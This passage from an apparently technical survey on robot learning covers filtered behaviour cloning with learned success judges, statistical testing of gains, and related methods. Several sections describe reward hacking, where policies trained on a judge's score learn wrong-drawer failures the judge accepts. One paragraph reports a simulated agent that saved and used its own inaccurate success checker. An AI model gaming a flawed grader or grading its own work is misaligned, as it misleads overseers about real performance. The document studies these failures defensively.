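After one round, the success rate has more than doubled, but the robot also handles the wrong object more often than before. An outcome becomes more common whenever the judge accepts it at a higher rate than attempts overall. The judge accepts 60% of wrong-object failures but only 41.5% of all attempts at the start, so these failures become more common. After one round it accepts 76% of all attempts, and they start to become less common. If the judge accepted 95% of wrong-object failures, slightly more than its rate for successes, the success rate would peak at 57% after two rounds and then decline.

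Estimating contamination from an early test of the judge can be misleading (last column). A team that still relied on the original 21% would expect failures to make up 11% of the data kept in the second round, but the true share is 23%.

The decline in wrong-object failures also depends on some randomness in the attempts or the verdicts. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deterministic judge gives the same image the same verdict every time. If the robot could exactly repeat the attempts that passed, they would all pass again, and the shares would stay at 65%, 6% and 29%.

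### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, produced this pattern with two of the judges described earlier, Robometer and RoboReward. They trained with reinforcement learning on the judge's score rather than by filtering attempts. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. For comparison, other training runs used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

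Each run used 5,040 practice attempts, and the team tested every policy on the same 512 simulated trials. They also tested some policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials per row of the table.

| Source of the reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
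| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, altered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Both rose in all five runs and in three repeat runs. On the real arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than those trained on the simulator's measurement (95% interval 4 to 25). Liang and colleagues found that Robometer avoided much of the damage caused by RoboReward's wrong-object errors, but on this task it did little better than RoboReward.

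Robometer's accuracy gave no warning. Before practice, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. That figure is an average over two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Only 72 of the policy's 424 failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer, so

$$0.850 \approx 0.17\times 0.539 + 0.83\times 0.914.$$

Robometer scored 0.914 at distinguishing successes from attempts that had achieved little, but only 0.539 at distinguishing successes from attempts that had opened the wrong drawer. Guessing would score 0.5.

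Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The ideal policy gives each trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. A filter would replace the exponential with 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so both outcomes grew at the expense of the low-scoring failures.

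The experiment did not include filtered behaviour cloning, but its measurements suggest a similar problem. Robometer's published training recipe counts an attempt as successful once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Attempts by other policies in the same study exceeded this threshold in 73% of successes, 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 1.6% of other failures. If those rates held for the starting policy, a filter would keep about 65 successes, 64 wrong-drawer failures and 6 other failures from its 512 attempts, so almost half the training data would show the robot opening the wrong drawer.

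To find the cause, the team rescored the same images under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every score dropped almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer (0.75 on average) than to those that opened the top one (0.60). Its score depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

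### A test before training, and a repair

A team can use the same reasoning to test the judge before training. They collect one batch of attempts from the starting policy, label each by outcome, and score them all with the judge. It is a warning sign if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. In these studies the test took 120 to 512 attempts, a tenth or less of a training run and few enough for a person to label from video.

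Deciding what a failure competes with takes some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt. A second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the right cube. The test gave a warning for one of three cube arrangements, and in that arrangement, training on Robometer's score raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. Wrong stacks disappeared in the other two, even though one of them was the same as the flagged arrangement except that the cubes had swapped places.

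The test was right in all nine studies, and the team had recorded seven of the predictions before training. However, the studies covered only these two tasks and often shared a starting policy. The equivalent test for a filter compares how often it accepts each kind of failure with the average acceptance rate.

The repair changes the images that the judge scores. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and redraws the frames. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. The last row of the table above shows the result on the drawer task. On the stacking arrangement that had triggered the warning, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong stacks remained. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help.

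A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved more than 1 mm, lowered the success rate from 17% to 5%. The starting policy moved another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule removed the reward from almost all of them.

The repair requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in each instruction. It also removes evidence of side effects. If the robot opens both drawers, the altered images show only the middle one open, and the attempt gets full credit.

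### Fewer failures that are harder to see

A judge's error rate can change as the policy changes, even when the training labels are perfect. Guan and colleagues had a simulated arm try to put a 4 cm cube into a tray. The policy was a scripted controller whose settings, such as where to lower the cube, how far, and whether to let go, were drawn from a probability distribution. In each round, the controller made 100 attempts, and the team refitted the distribution to those that the simulator confirmed as successes. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, also judged each attempt from a final image taken by a low camera in front of the tray, but its judgments were not used for training.

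A common failure was a hover, in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions of the experiment, each with five rounds. The middle column shows a control in which the team refitted the distribution to all attempts, including failures.

| | No training | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
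| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training on true successes reduced the hovers (attempts that leave the cube hanging) that the judge accepted as successes from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. But the judge missed half of the hovers that remained, up from 31.1%, so as an alarm, it is less likely to catch a hover when one occurs.

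The tray's shape explains most of this. Its rim is 2 cm above the floor, and the front camera can't see the gap beneath a cube held lower than that. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. Training had shifted the remaining hovers downwards. An earlier check of the judge had not revealed the problem because all 32 hovers in it were above the rim, and the judge correctly rejected them.

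The control shows that refitting alone caused part of the shift. The original controller chose heights evenly between 4 and 50 mm, while the refitted one drew them from a skewed bell curve with more of its weight below the rim. The judge's miss rate rose by 19 points, about 10 of them from refitting and the other 9 from selecting true successes.

The controller's design also limits how far the result generalises. Its probability of letting go was capped at 98% and always reached that cap after training, so about one attempt in fifty at the tray still ended with the cube in the gripper. Releases and hovers shared one height setting, so learning to release the cube lower also lowered the hovers. A neural policy may not link the two. The main result comes from one simulated task, one judge and one camera, so it shows that such a shift can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

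Guan and colleagues also ran experiments in which a judge did select the training data. The results support the earlier argument that consistent errors do more harm than random ones. In one experiment, a smaller judge often accepted attempts that had left the cube on the table behind the tray. After six rounds, 15.4% of attempts ended that way and 75.8% succeeded. The team then repeated the training, but shuffled the judge's verdicts separately among the true successes and among the failures. Each round still had as many mistakes as the judge had made on those attempts, but the mistakes were spread at random. With the shuffled verdicts, 1.2% of attempts left the cube behind the tray and 92.8% succeeded. Shuffling clearly reduced such failures in four of the eight combinations of judge, task and camera, and the results for the other four were inconclusive.

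### Successes that conceal unsafe conduct

A judge can also be right that an attempt succeeded but accept conduct that nobody wants the robot to learn. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked recordings from existing simulated benchmarks against limits on conduct throughout the attempt. For example, contact forces had to stay below 200 newtons, other objects could not move by more than 5 mm, and a carried object could not tilt by more than 15 degrees where tilting might spill it. On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, the fifteen policies with average success rates above 90% each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of attempts. On a set of kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one limit in 38% to 56% of its successful attempts.

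Some of these limits may be too strict for the task. When policies moved an item from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy broke at least one limit. In a small test on a real arm, people checked videos only for slips and disturbed objects, and judged 4 of 26 successes unsafe. In all four, the object had slipped or dropped too early but still landed in the box.

Filtering on success alone accepts safe and unsafe successes equally, so both replace failures and the ratio between them stays the same. A comparison of five kitchen policies is consistent with this, although the policies did not come from successive rounds of training. Their success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the unsafe share of their successes stayed between 45% and 48%. Unsafe successes made up 20% of all attempts by the least successful policy and 38% of all attempts by the most successful.

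A final image shows only some of what goes wrong during an attempt. An object the arm pushed aside usually stays there, so comparing the first and last frames can reveal it. Excessive force typically lasted no more than a fifth of a second, and the judge would need force data to detect it.

Unsafe successes are more common on tasks whose most direct solution is dangerous. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 such tasks in simulation for *SafeStage*. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that has a bottle standing on it. About 71% of successes by four policies were unsafe. When the instruction described the particular hazard, safe successes fell from 9.8% to 5.9% of attempts. In *ManiGuard*, by Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), 6% to 21% of successes on 200 household tasks broke a safety rule. *OopsieVerse* (2026), which simulates damage to objects, found that NVIDIA's GR00T policy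 had a much lower success rate when only safe completions counted.

### Filtering on the whole attempt

The obvious response is to keep only attempts that were safe from start to finish. Peng and colleagues do this with a program that checks every time step against written rules and permanently marks an attempt as unsafe once it breaks one. They released 8,000 demonstrations that completed the task and passed this check. Training on such data raised safe completion from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the policy. The robot still broke a rule in 21% to 42% of the attempts in which it engaged with the task's objects, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not solve this. The data came from a motion planner and human operators, not from the policies' own attempts.

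Fan and colleagues tested the filter on a policy's own successes. In 1,600 attempts across ten simulated tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 1,577 times, but 202 of those successes broke a limit, nearly always by disturbing another object. They then compared several ways of using this data, testing each trained policy 200 times.

| Training data | Success | Attempts within all limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% |
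| Random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Safe successes with the widest margins | 98.5% | 86.5% |
| Safe successes, two riskiest tasks repeated | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| Pairs of safe and unsafe successes, average of three runs | 98.7% | 90.8% |

The safety filter made little difference, and with 200 attempts per policy, chance could explain gaps of two or three points. One likely reason is the usual shortage of successes from difficult situations. The riskiest task was to lift a bowl off a small dish and put it on a plate. Only 61 of the 160 practice attempts at it were safe successes, and each filtered dataset used about half of those, so this task supplied less than 5% of the training examples. The policy broke a limit in 15 of 20 tests on this task both before and after training on the safest successes. Repeating the safe examples from the two riskiest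 tasks reduced this to 8 of 20, but unsafe successes on the other risky task rose from 9 to 11.

The last row used a form of preference training, which raises the probability of a safe success relative to an unsafe one from the same starting state. It worked best, although its three runs ranged from 88.5% to 94.5%. Filtering discards the unsafe success in each pair, which contains information about what to avoid.

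A safety filter also makes usable attempts rarer. On the *SafeStage* tasks, policies succeeded in 34% of attempts and succeeded safely in 9.8%, so collecting one safe success would take about ten attempts instead of three.

### A checking routine

Before the first round, the team should watch a sample of the policy's attempts and sort the failures by type, noting which object the robot handled. They can then work out how often the judge accepts each type. Any type that the judge accepts more often than it accepts attempts overall is likely to become more common, so the team needs to add a second check, change the judge or install a new camera before training starts.

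After each round, a human reviewer should label a fresh random sample of attempts, including some that the judge rejected. The team should record missed failures both as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures, because the tray experiment shows that the two can move in opposite directions. The reviewer needs any force data and the whole recording, including a few seconds after the robot lets go. *SafeStage* keeps the simulation running for five seconds after the goal is reached, which is long enough to show an orange rolling off a plate.

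As the policy improves, random samples will contain too few failures to measure the judge's errors. Hovers made up 1.8% of the trained tray policy's attempts, so finding 30 of them would take about 1,700 attempts. It is quicker to stage cases on either side of the boundary between success and failure, such as a cube held just above the tray floor, a plug not quite pushed in, or the right action performed on a neighbouring object. The staged cases should include positions where something might block the camera's view, and the team should add new cases when the policy starts failing in new ways.

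These cases can also help to choose a second camera. When Guan and colleagues showed the judge the 160 below-rim hovers from other angles, it accepted all of them from an oblique angle, 16 from the side and none from directly above. In their training experiments, they used a second view to check attempts that had passed the first. Final success ranged from 93.8% to 97.4% across the eight settings, compared with 97.0% for training on perfect labels. The setting with the hidden space behind the tray improved from 75.6% to 94.0%.

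Raising the judge's threshold was less reliable. It improved success by about 11 points in three settings, but in another it rejected so many real successes that the final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. If the judge accepts a staged failure from every available angle, the team needs a different kind of evidence, such as the gripper's reading of whether it still holds the object.

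## Testing whether a round helped

The judge that selected the training data should not also score the result, because its score will tend to rise even if the robot gets worse. An ideal round never lowers the share of attempts that meet the criterion used to select them, whatever that criterion is. In the bottle example, where the camera cannot show a pinched cap slipping, one round lowers the true success rate from 38.0% to 37.3% but raises the share of attempts that the judge accepts from 60.4% to 61.7%.

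A person or sensor can score the test instead, if they don't share the judge's blind spots. Someone watching recordings from the same camera would miss the same slips. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey by Luo and colleagues, notes that RoboCat's team used learned classifiers during practice but counted the final successes by hand. In SILVR's real-robot tests, human judgments were used both to select the data and to score the outcome. The survey also describes a simulated agent that saved its own success checker for later use. The checker was wrong about 91% of the 699 later attempts it accepted, and the run ended at 4.6% success, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without it.

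### Scenes that practice did not use

The test should use starting scenes that appeared in neither the practice attempts nor the demonstrations, but new random draws from the same narrow range may not be enough. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* using CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row. Drawing new task sequences changed the average number of tasks completed by at most 0.11. But the standard test always starts the blocks in the same positions, although the training data varies them. When the team varied them in the test too, one policy's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14.

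One small model could not read instructions and only looked up each task by number, yet it came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four LIBERO task suites. A high LIBERO score therefore does not show that a policy understands language. To test whether a policy follows instructions, a team has to vary them while keeping the scene the same.

A test set becomes less independent each time it is used to choose a checkpoint, so the final comparison needs scenes not used for selection. Simulated trials also cannot replace real ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials but 47 of 50 real trials of the same task.

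### How little twenty trials prove

After practice, the better grocery-packing policy went from 12 successes in 20 trials to 17 in 20. Fisher's exact test asks how often two equally good policies would differ this much. The 40 trials contain 11 failures, and if the policies are equally good, those failures could fall in any of the 40 trials with equal probability. The chance that exactly $k$ of them fall to the old policy is

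$$P(k)=\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{11-k}\Big/\binom{40}{11}.$$

The old policy had 8 of the 11 failures. If the two policies were equally good, the chances of it having 8, 9, 10 or 11 of them would be 0.0621, 0.0138, 0.0016 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.078. A gap this large in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided $p$-value is 0.155, meaning that equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 48, so the result is too uncertain to show whether practice helped.

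The number of trials $n$ needed per policy depends on the true success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ and their average $\bar p$. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

For a true rise from 60% to 85%, the two terms in the numerator are 1.238 and 0.510, so $n=(1.748)^2/0.0625=48.9$, or 49 trials per policy. Fisher's test is stricter and needs about 57. With 20 trials per policy, the chance of detecting this rise is about 42%. Smaller gains need many more trials. *Physical AI* gives 356 per policy for a rise from 60% to 70%, which matches the formula. A team should base its number of trials on the smallest gain it cares about, not on the gain observed in a small first test, which may be partly luck.

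A team can often run fewer trials by using a sequential test, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which lets it stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test accounts for repeated checks of the results, which would cause too many false alarms with an ordinary test. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to scores for partial progress. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one difference took 80 trials to establish from successes and failures, but only 18 with such scores. However, a robot can make more partial progress without completing the task more often.

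### Pairing starts and repeating the training

Testing both policies from the same starting states removes the luck of one policy getting easier scenes. An operator can recreate a scene by lining up the live camera image with a saved one. The team then compares only the starts where one policy succeeded and the other failed, and McNemar's test asks whether a coin toss could explain the split. If $\psi$ is the share of such starts and $\Delta$ the true gain, the number of pairs needed is

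$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\Delta^2}\big)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Suppose the success rate rises from 60% to 85% and the new policy still succeeds wherever the old one did. Then $\psi$ is 0.25, and 29 pairs are enough. If the two policies' results are unrelated, $\psi$ is 0.43 and the test needs 52 pairs, so pairing has no benefit. The pairs also show where the new policy fails and the old one succeeded. In a simulated comparison in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), the new policy succeeded in 19 cases where the other had failed, but failed in 8 where the other had succeeded ($p = 0.052$).

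Jiang and colleagues checked claims of a new best result on LIBERO and found that the reported averages were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of them. Many of the other gains may be real, but confirming them would require the results of individual trials.

Repeating a trial from the same start adds less information than using a new start. If each start is tried $m$ times and results from the same start have correlation $r$, then $N$ attempts give about as much information as $N/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent ones. With ten attempts per start and a correlation of 0.9, 100 attempts are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. That correlation is plausible, since in *SIME*'s can task ten attempts from the same start nearly always had the same result. If the robot works without resets, each job depends on what earlier jobs left behind. For such runs, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026)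 recommends treating the whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence.

The same training data can also produce a better or worse policy depending on the random seed. More test trials of one policy do not reduce this uncertainty. Suppose policies trained on the same data have true success rates that average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing one of them 100 times estimates the method's average with a standard error of 6.4 points. Testing four of them 25 times each takes the same robot time and reduces the standard error to 4.7 points.

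The order of the trials matters too. Mirchandani and colleagues saw an unchanged policy get worse over a day as its oven mitt deformed, so testing the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon could hide a real improvement or suggest a false one. A protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, summarised in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, avoids this by alternating the policies within one session. Under the protocol, the person scoring also does not know which policy is running, and the team writes down the success criteria beforehand.

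Results for each task should appear beside the average, because a large gain on one task can hide a loss on another. Results for a single task are less certain than the average, however. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, warns that ten trials leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when a policy succeeds half the time, and recommends at least 100 trials per task for claims about individual tasks. Testing many tasks also makes false alarms more likely. If performance hasn't changed on any of 20 tasks, separate tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of flagging at least one. A team can retest the flagged tasks in new trials before drawing conclusions.

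### Controls that separate the causes

Even a convincing improvement does not show that selecting successes caused it, because the robot also got more training, more data and more time on the task. Each comparison in the table tests a different explanation for the improvement.

| Compare the new policy with | A better result rules out that the gain came only from |
|---|---|
| The original policy, retested in the same session | Changes in the robot, objects or room |
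| A copy trained for as many steps on the old data | Longer training |
| A copy trained on as many extra human demonstrations | Having more successful examples |
| A copy trained on as many unfiltered attempts | Seeing the robot's own behaviour |
| Another method given the same robot time | More time on the robot |

Extra training can itself account for a good part of the gain. In *CoachSI*'s equal-budget comparison, further training on human demonstrations raised success by 2.0 points, while training on the policy's own successes raised it by 4.5 points.

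The unfiltered control should train on the same number of recordings as the filtered run. If a robot made 82 attempts to get 20 successes, the control should train on 20 attempts drawn at random from the 82, of which about five would be successes. In the ideal case, cloning a policy's unfiltered attempts leaves the policy unchanged, so any real gain in this control has a cause other than filtering, such as a network that needed more training on the camera images.

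Comparing a robot's successes with an equal number of human demonstrations shows which kind of example improves the policy more, but not which is the better use of robot time. Collecting twenty successes with the weaker grocery policy could take nearly seven hours, and an operator might record many more than twenty demonstrations in that time. A fair count of robot time includes failed attempts and resets. Luo and colleagues found that studies count differently. One reports 300 attempts per condition but excludes resets, human interventions, and attempts used to set up and calibrate the system.

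The differences between these controls can be small. A true gap of 2.5 points, like the one *CoachSI* measured between the policy's own successes and more human demonstrations, would take about 6,300 unpaired trials per policy to detect reliably, which is feasible only in simulation. On a real robot, the most useful control is probably whatever the team would otherwise do with the time, usually collecting more demonstrations.

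A team may also have to decide whether to keep an update before it has firm evidence. Luo and colleagues cite an artificial pushing task in which a very cautious acceptance test rejected every update and a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs of the full loop, the system learned better when it accepted every update than when it used either test. But in another simulated system, the success rate was 73.8% when the system kept only verified improvements and 65.8% when it fine-tuned on a fixed schedule. A team can therefore sometimes keep a round after an inconclusive test, but it should save the old weights in case later trials show a decline.

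### A cheap warning that nothing changed

Before testing on the robot, a team can check whether training changed the policy at all. Russo showed that, in the ideal case, the size of the change equals the relative gain. To estimate that size, the team divides the new policy's probability of each action in the successful recordings by the old policy's, averages the ratios and subtracts one. For the bottle, the ratios are 0.53 for the pinch, 1.32 for the side grip and 2.11 for the wrap. Their average over the successes is 1.274, which matches the 27.4% gain.

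For a task with many decisions, the team adds up the changes over a whole successful attempt. If the total were only 0.02 for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, the expected gain would be about 1.2 points. Detecting that would take roughly 26,000 trials per policy, so a test of twenty would be pointless. The team would do better to look for more varied attempts or train for longer.

A large change does not prove success, and how the measure behaves in realistic training is still unknown. The measure is also hard to compute, because many VLAs generate actions by flow matching, which does not directly give an action's probability. Small errors in the ratios could also add up over 18,000 actions. Measuring the distance between the movements that the two policies produce from the same random noise would be easier, but Russo's result does not apply to that distance.

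### Better behaviour or a better way of improving

A robot can improve for many rounds without getting better at learning. In ordinary filtered behaviour cloning, people fix in advance the rules for collecting attempts, judging them and training on them, and only the policy changes. In recursive self-improvement, the system also improves those rules. For example, it might change how it selects attempts, keep the change, and learn more from the next round.

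Three surveys from October 2026 set out what would count as evidence for this in robots. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, measure what an improvement procedure $\varphi$ adds to a starting policy $x_0$ within a budget $B$:

$$G(\varphi)=J\big(U_\varphi^{B}(x_0)\big)-J(x_0).$$

$U_\varphi^B(x_0)$ is the policy that the procedure produces, and $J$ is its score on an independent test. To compare an old and a new procedure, a team applies both to identical copies of the same policy with the same budget and subtracts one gain from the other. Giving both procedures the same data tests how well they use it, while letting each collect its own also tests how well they collect it. The new procedure's gain must also be positive, because a procedure that makes the policy worse can still beat one that makes it even worse.

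Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, use six levels, and Han and colleagues use four.

| What the evidence shows | Zhou and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The robot adapts only during the current attempt | L0 | L0 |
| Its performance improves and the gain lasts | L1 on the same task, L3 across tasks | L1 |
| It also revises how it learns and keeps using the revision | L2 on the same task, L4 across tasks | L2 |
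| The revised procedure teaches better than the old one in a controlled test | L5 | L3 |

The same level number can mean different things in the two schemes. Zhou and colleagues put a system at L0 if its lasting changes depend on people correcting or labelling attempts during practice, while Han and colleagues record human help separately from the level. The grocery-packing robot relied on an operator's labels, so if its gain is real, it would be L0 in Zhou's scheme and L1 in Han's. More rounds would not raise it to L2 in either scheme, because the procedure never changes.

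Luo and colleagues apply a stricter test for recursion. They call the part that revises the learning procedure the improver. First, the improver must write better procedures for new failures when it has knowledge from earlier repairs than when that knowledge is withheld. Second, the improved improver must use this knowledge to revise itself, and the new version must outperform both the improver it came from and a revision made without the knowledge.

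Zhou and colleagues conclude that the work they surveyed has not demonstrated physical recursive self-improvement as they define it. Luo and colleagues found controlled evidence on real robots that revising one part of the procedure, such as refreshing the success judge, can improve later learning. They found only uncontrolled results in simulation for their first requirement, and no controlled results from any physical system for their second. Han and colleagues see evidence of lasting gains in capability, but say that controlled comparisons of the kind they propose are still needed to show that a revised procedure has a reusable advantage.

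Similar experiments already exist in software. Luo and colleagues cite *HyperAgents*, in which AI agents designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. Across five runs of each version, the median score was 0.372 when the agent in charge of improvement could revise itself and 0.213 when it stayed fixed. Luo and colleagues estimate that testing both of their requirements on a physical robot would take about 1,200 practice attempts per random seed, not counting the final evaluation or resets. At five minutes per attempt, that is 100 hours of robot time per seed.

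## How other uses of feedback compare

Filtered behaviour cloning labels each attempt only as a success or a failure, then discards the failures. Other methods extract more information from the same robot time. A person can supply the action the robot should have taken, a learned model can score every action separately, or engineers can leave the policy unchanged and steer it from outside. The fairest test would give every method the same attempts, but few studies include filtered behaviour cloning in such a test. More often the baseline is a similar method, such as training only on individually selected actions.

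### A person supplies the action

If a robot always fails from a certain state, its successful attempts contain no example of the right action there, but a person can provide one. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, the policy acts while an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches. The policy then trains on the demonstrations and all the examples collected so far, and the process repeats.

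The purpose is to stop small errors from compounding. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, and each mistake leaves it in an unfamiliar state from which it never recovers. In a 100-step task, it will spend about five steps off course on average, compared with 0.1 if it had learned to recover immediately. The expected number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length if the policy can't recover, but only in proportion to the length if it can.

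Labeling every state is awkward on a robot, so teams often use a human-gated version. An operator watches the attempt, takes over by remote control when something goes wrong, and hands control back afterward. The operator must be skilled and pay attention for the whole attempt, whereas a success label takes a glance at the end.

Corrections do not always help. In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) added them to $\pi_{0.5}$ on three tasks with a real two-armed robot. Success rose from 30% to 50% on packing a backpack and from 35% to 40% on closing a box, but fell from 35% to 15% on sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials each. If so, chance could explain any of the three changes.

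*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* gives reasons to expect mixed results from human corrections. An operator who takes over disrupts the attempt, operators are inconsistent, and they can't easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. The paper therefore uses corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not find by itself, and relies on practice for finer improvements.

### RECAP: a label for every action

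The method in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, called RECAP, keeps both the failures and the corrections. It has five steps.

1. A network called the value function learns to predict how many time steps remain until success, using every attempt so far. Each step has a reward of −1, a success ends with 0, and a failure ends with a large penalty.
2. The value function scores each short stretch of $N$ steps in the recordings by its advantage,

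$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

3. An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and a negative label otherwise.
4. Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts.
5. The policy trains on all the data with the labels as part of its input. When the robot works, the label is always positive.

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 3,000 steps, which is one minute on this robot. If it predicts 2,900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is $-50-2{,}900+3{,}000=50$, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the arm crumples the shirt and the estimate rises to 3,400, the advantage is −450. Ghasemipour and colleagues also predicted the remaining steps, but they trained their predictor on demonstrations alone and used it as a reward.

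In the ideal case, a policy given the positive label reproduces the actions that earned it. This is the same Bayes update as in filtered behaviour cloning, except that it conditions on "this action beat the threshold" instead of "this attempt succeeded". RECAP can therefore label actions within the same attempt differently. When a robot drops a jar, picks it up again and finishes the job, RECAP can label the drop negative and the recovery positive. When it packs eight items and drops the ninth, the first eight can still count as good examples. The label can also favour faster work, which a yes-or-no filter on success cannot do.

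The team tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso, starting from a model already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations, practice more than doubled successful jobs per hour for espresso and for mixed laundry that included button-up shirts, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the mixed laundry. One policy made espresso for 13 hours. In a narrower test, the policy at first often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

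None of these comparisons included plain filtered behaviour cloning. The closest was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which clones all the data but gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage, so poor actions have almost no influence. On the simpler laundry task, AWR trained on the same recordings reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy than RECAP. Training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous attempts, also gave worse results.

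RECAP had almost no advantage over AWR in a smaller experiment. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two updates on five real tasks, with 20 attempts per round and no human corrections. From a starting point of 41.3%, AWR reached 60.0% and RECAP 61.3%. This does not contradict the laundry experiment, which used a different policy and a looser threshold for the positive label, but it suggests that a team with forty attempts would probably gain little from the labels alone.

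RECAP also takes more computation than filtering. A round took about 200 GPU-hours on average, ranging from 20 to 520 depending on the task. People still label outcomes and reset the scene.

### Policy gradients

REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 ignores failures, as filtered behaviour cloning does. Most later policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average success rate:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho=\mathbb E\Big[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

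A failure now has a negative weight, which lowers the probability of its actions. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the baseline's contributions cancel out over all the actions the policy might take, but it can reduce the noise. In the bottle example, with one adjustable score per grip, subtracting the 38% success rate cuts the variance of the gradient estimate for the wrap grip by 58%, so the team could reach the same precision with about 40% as many attempts.

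GRPO, the method that Lochab and colleagues studied in language models, uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task as its baseline. It subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero, so GRPO, like filtering, provides no training signal. PPO, an older and widely used method, usually uses a learned value function as its baseline. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

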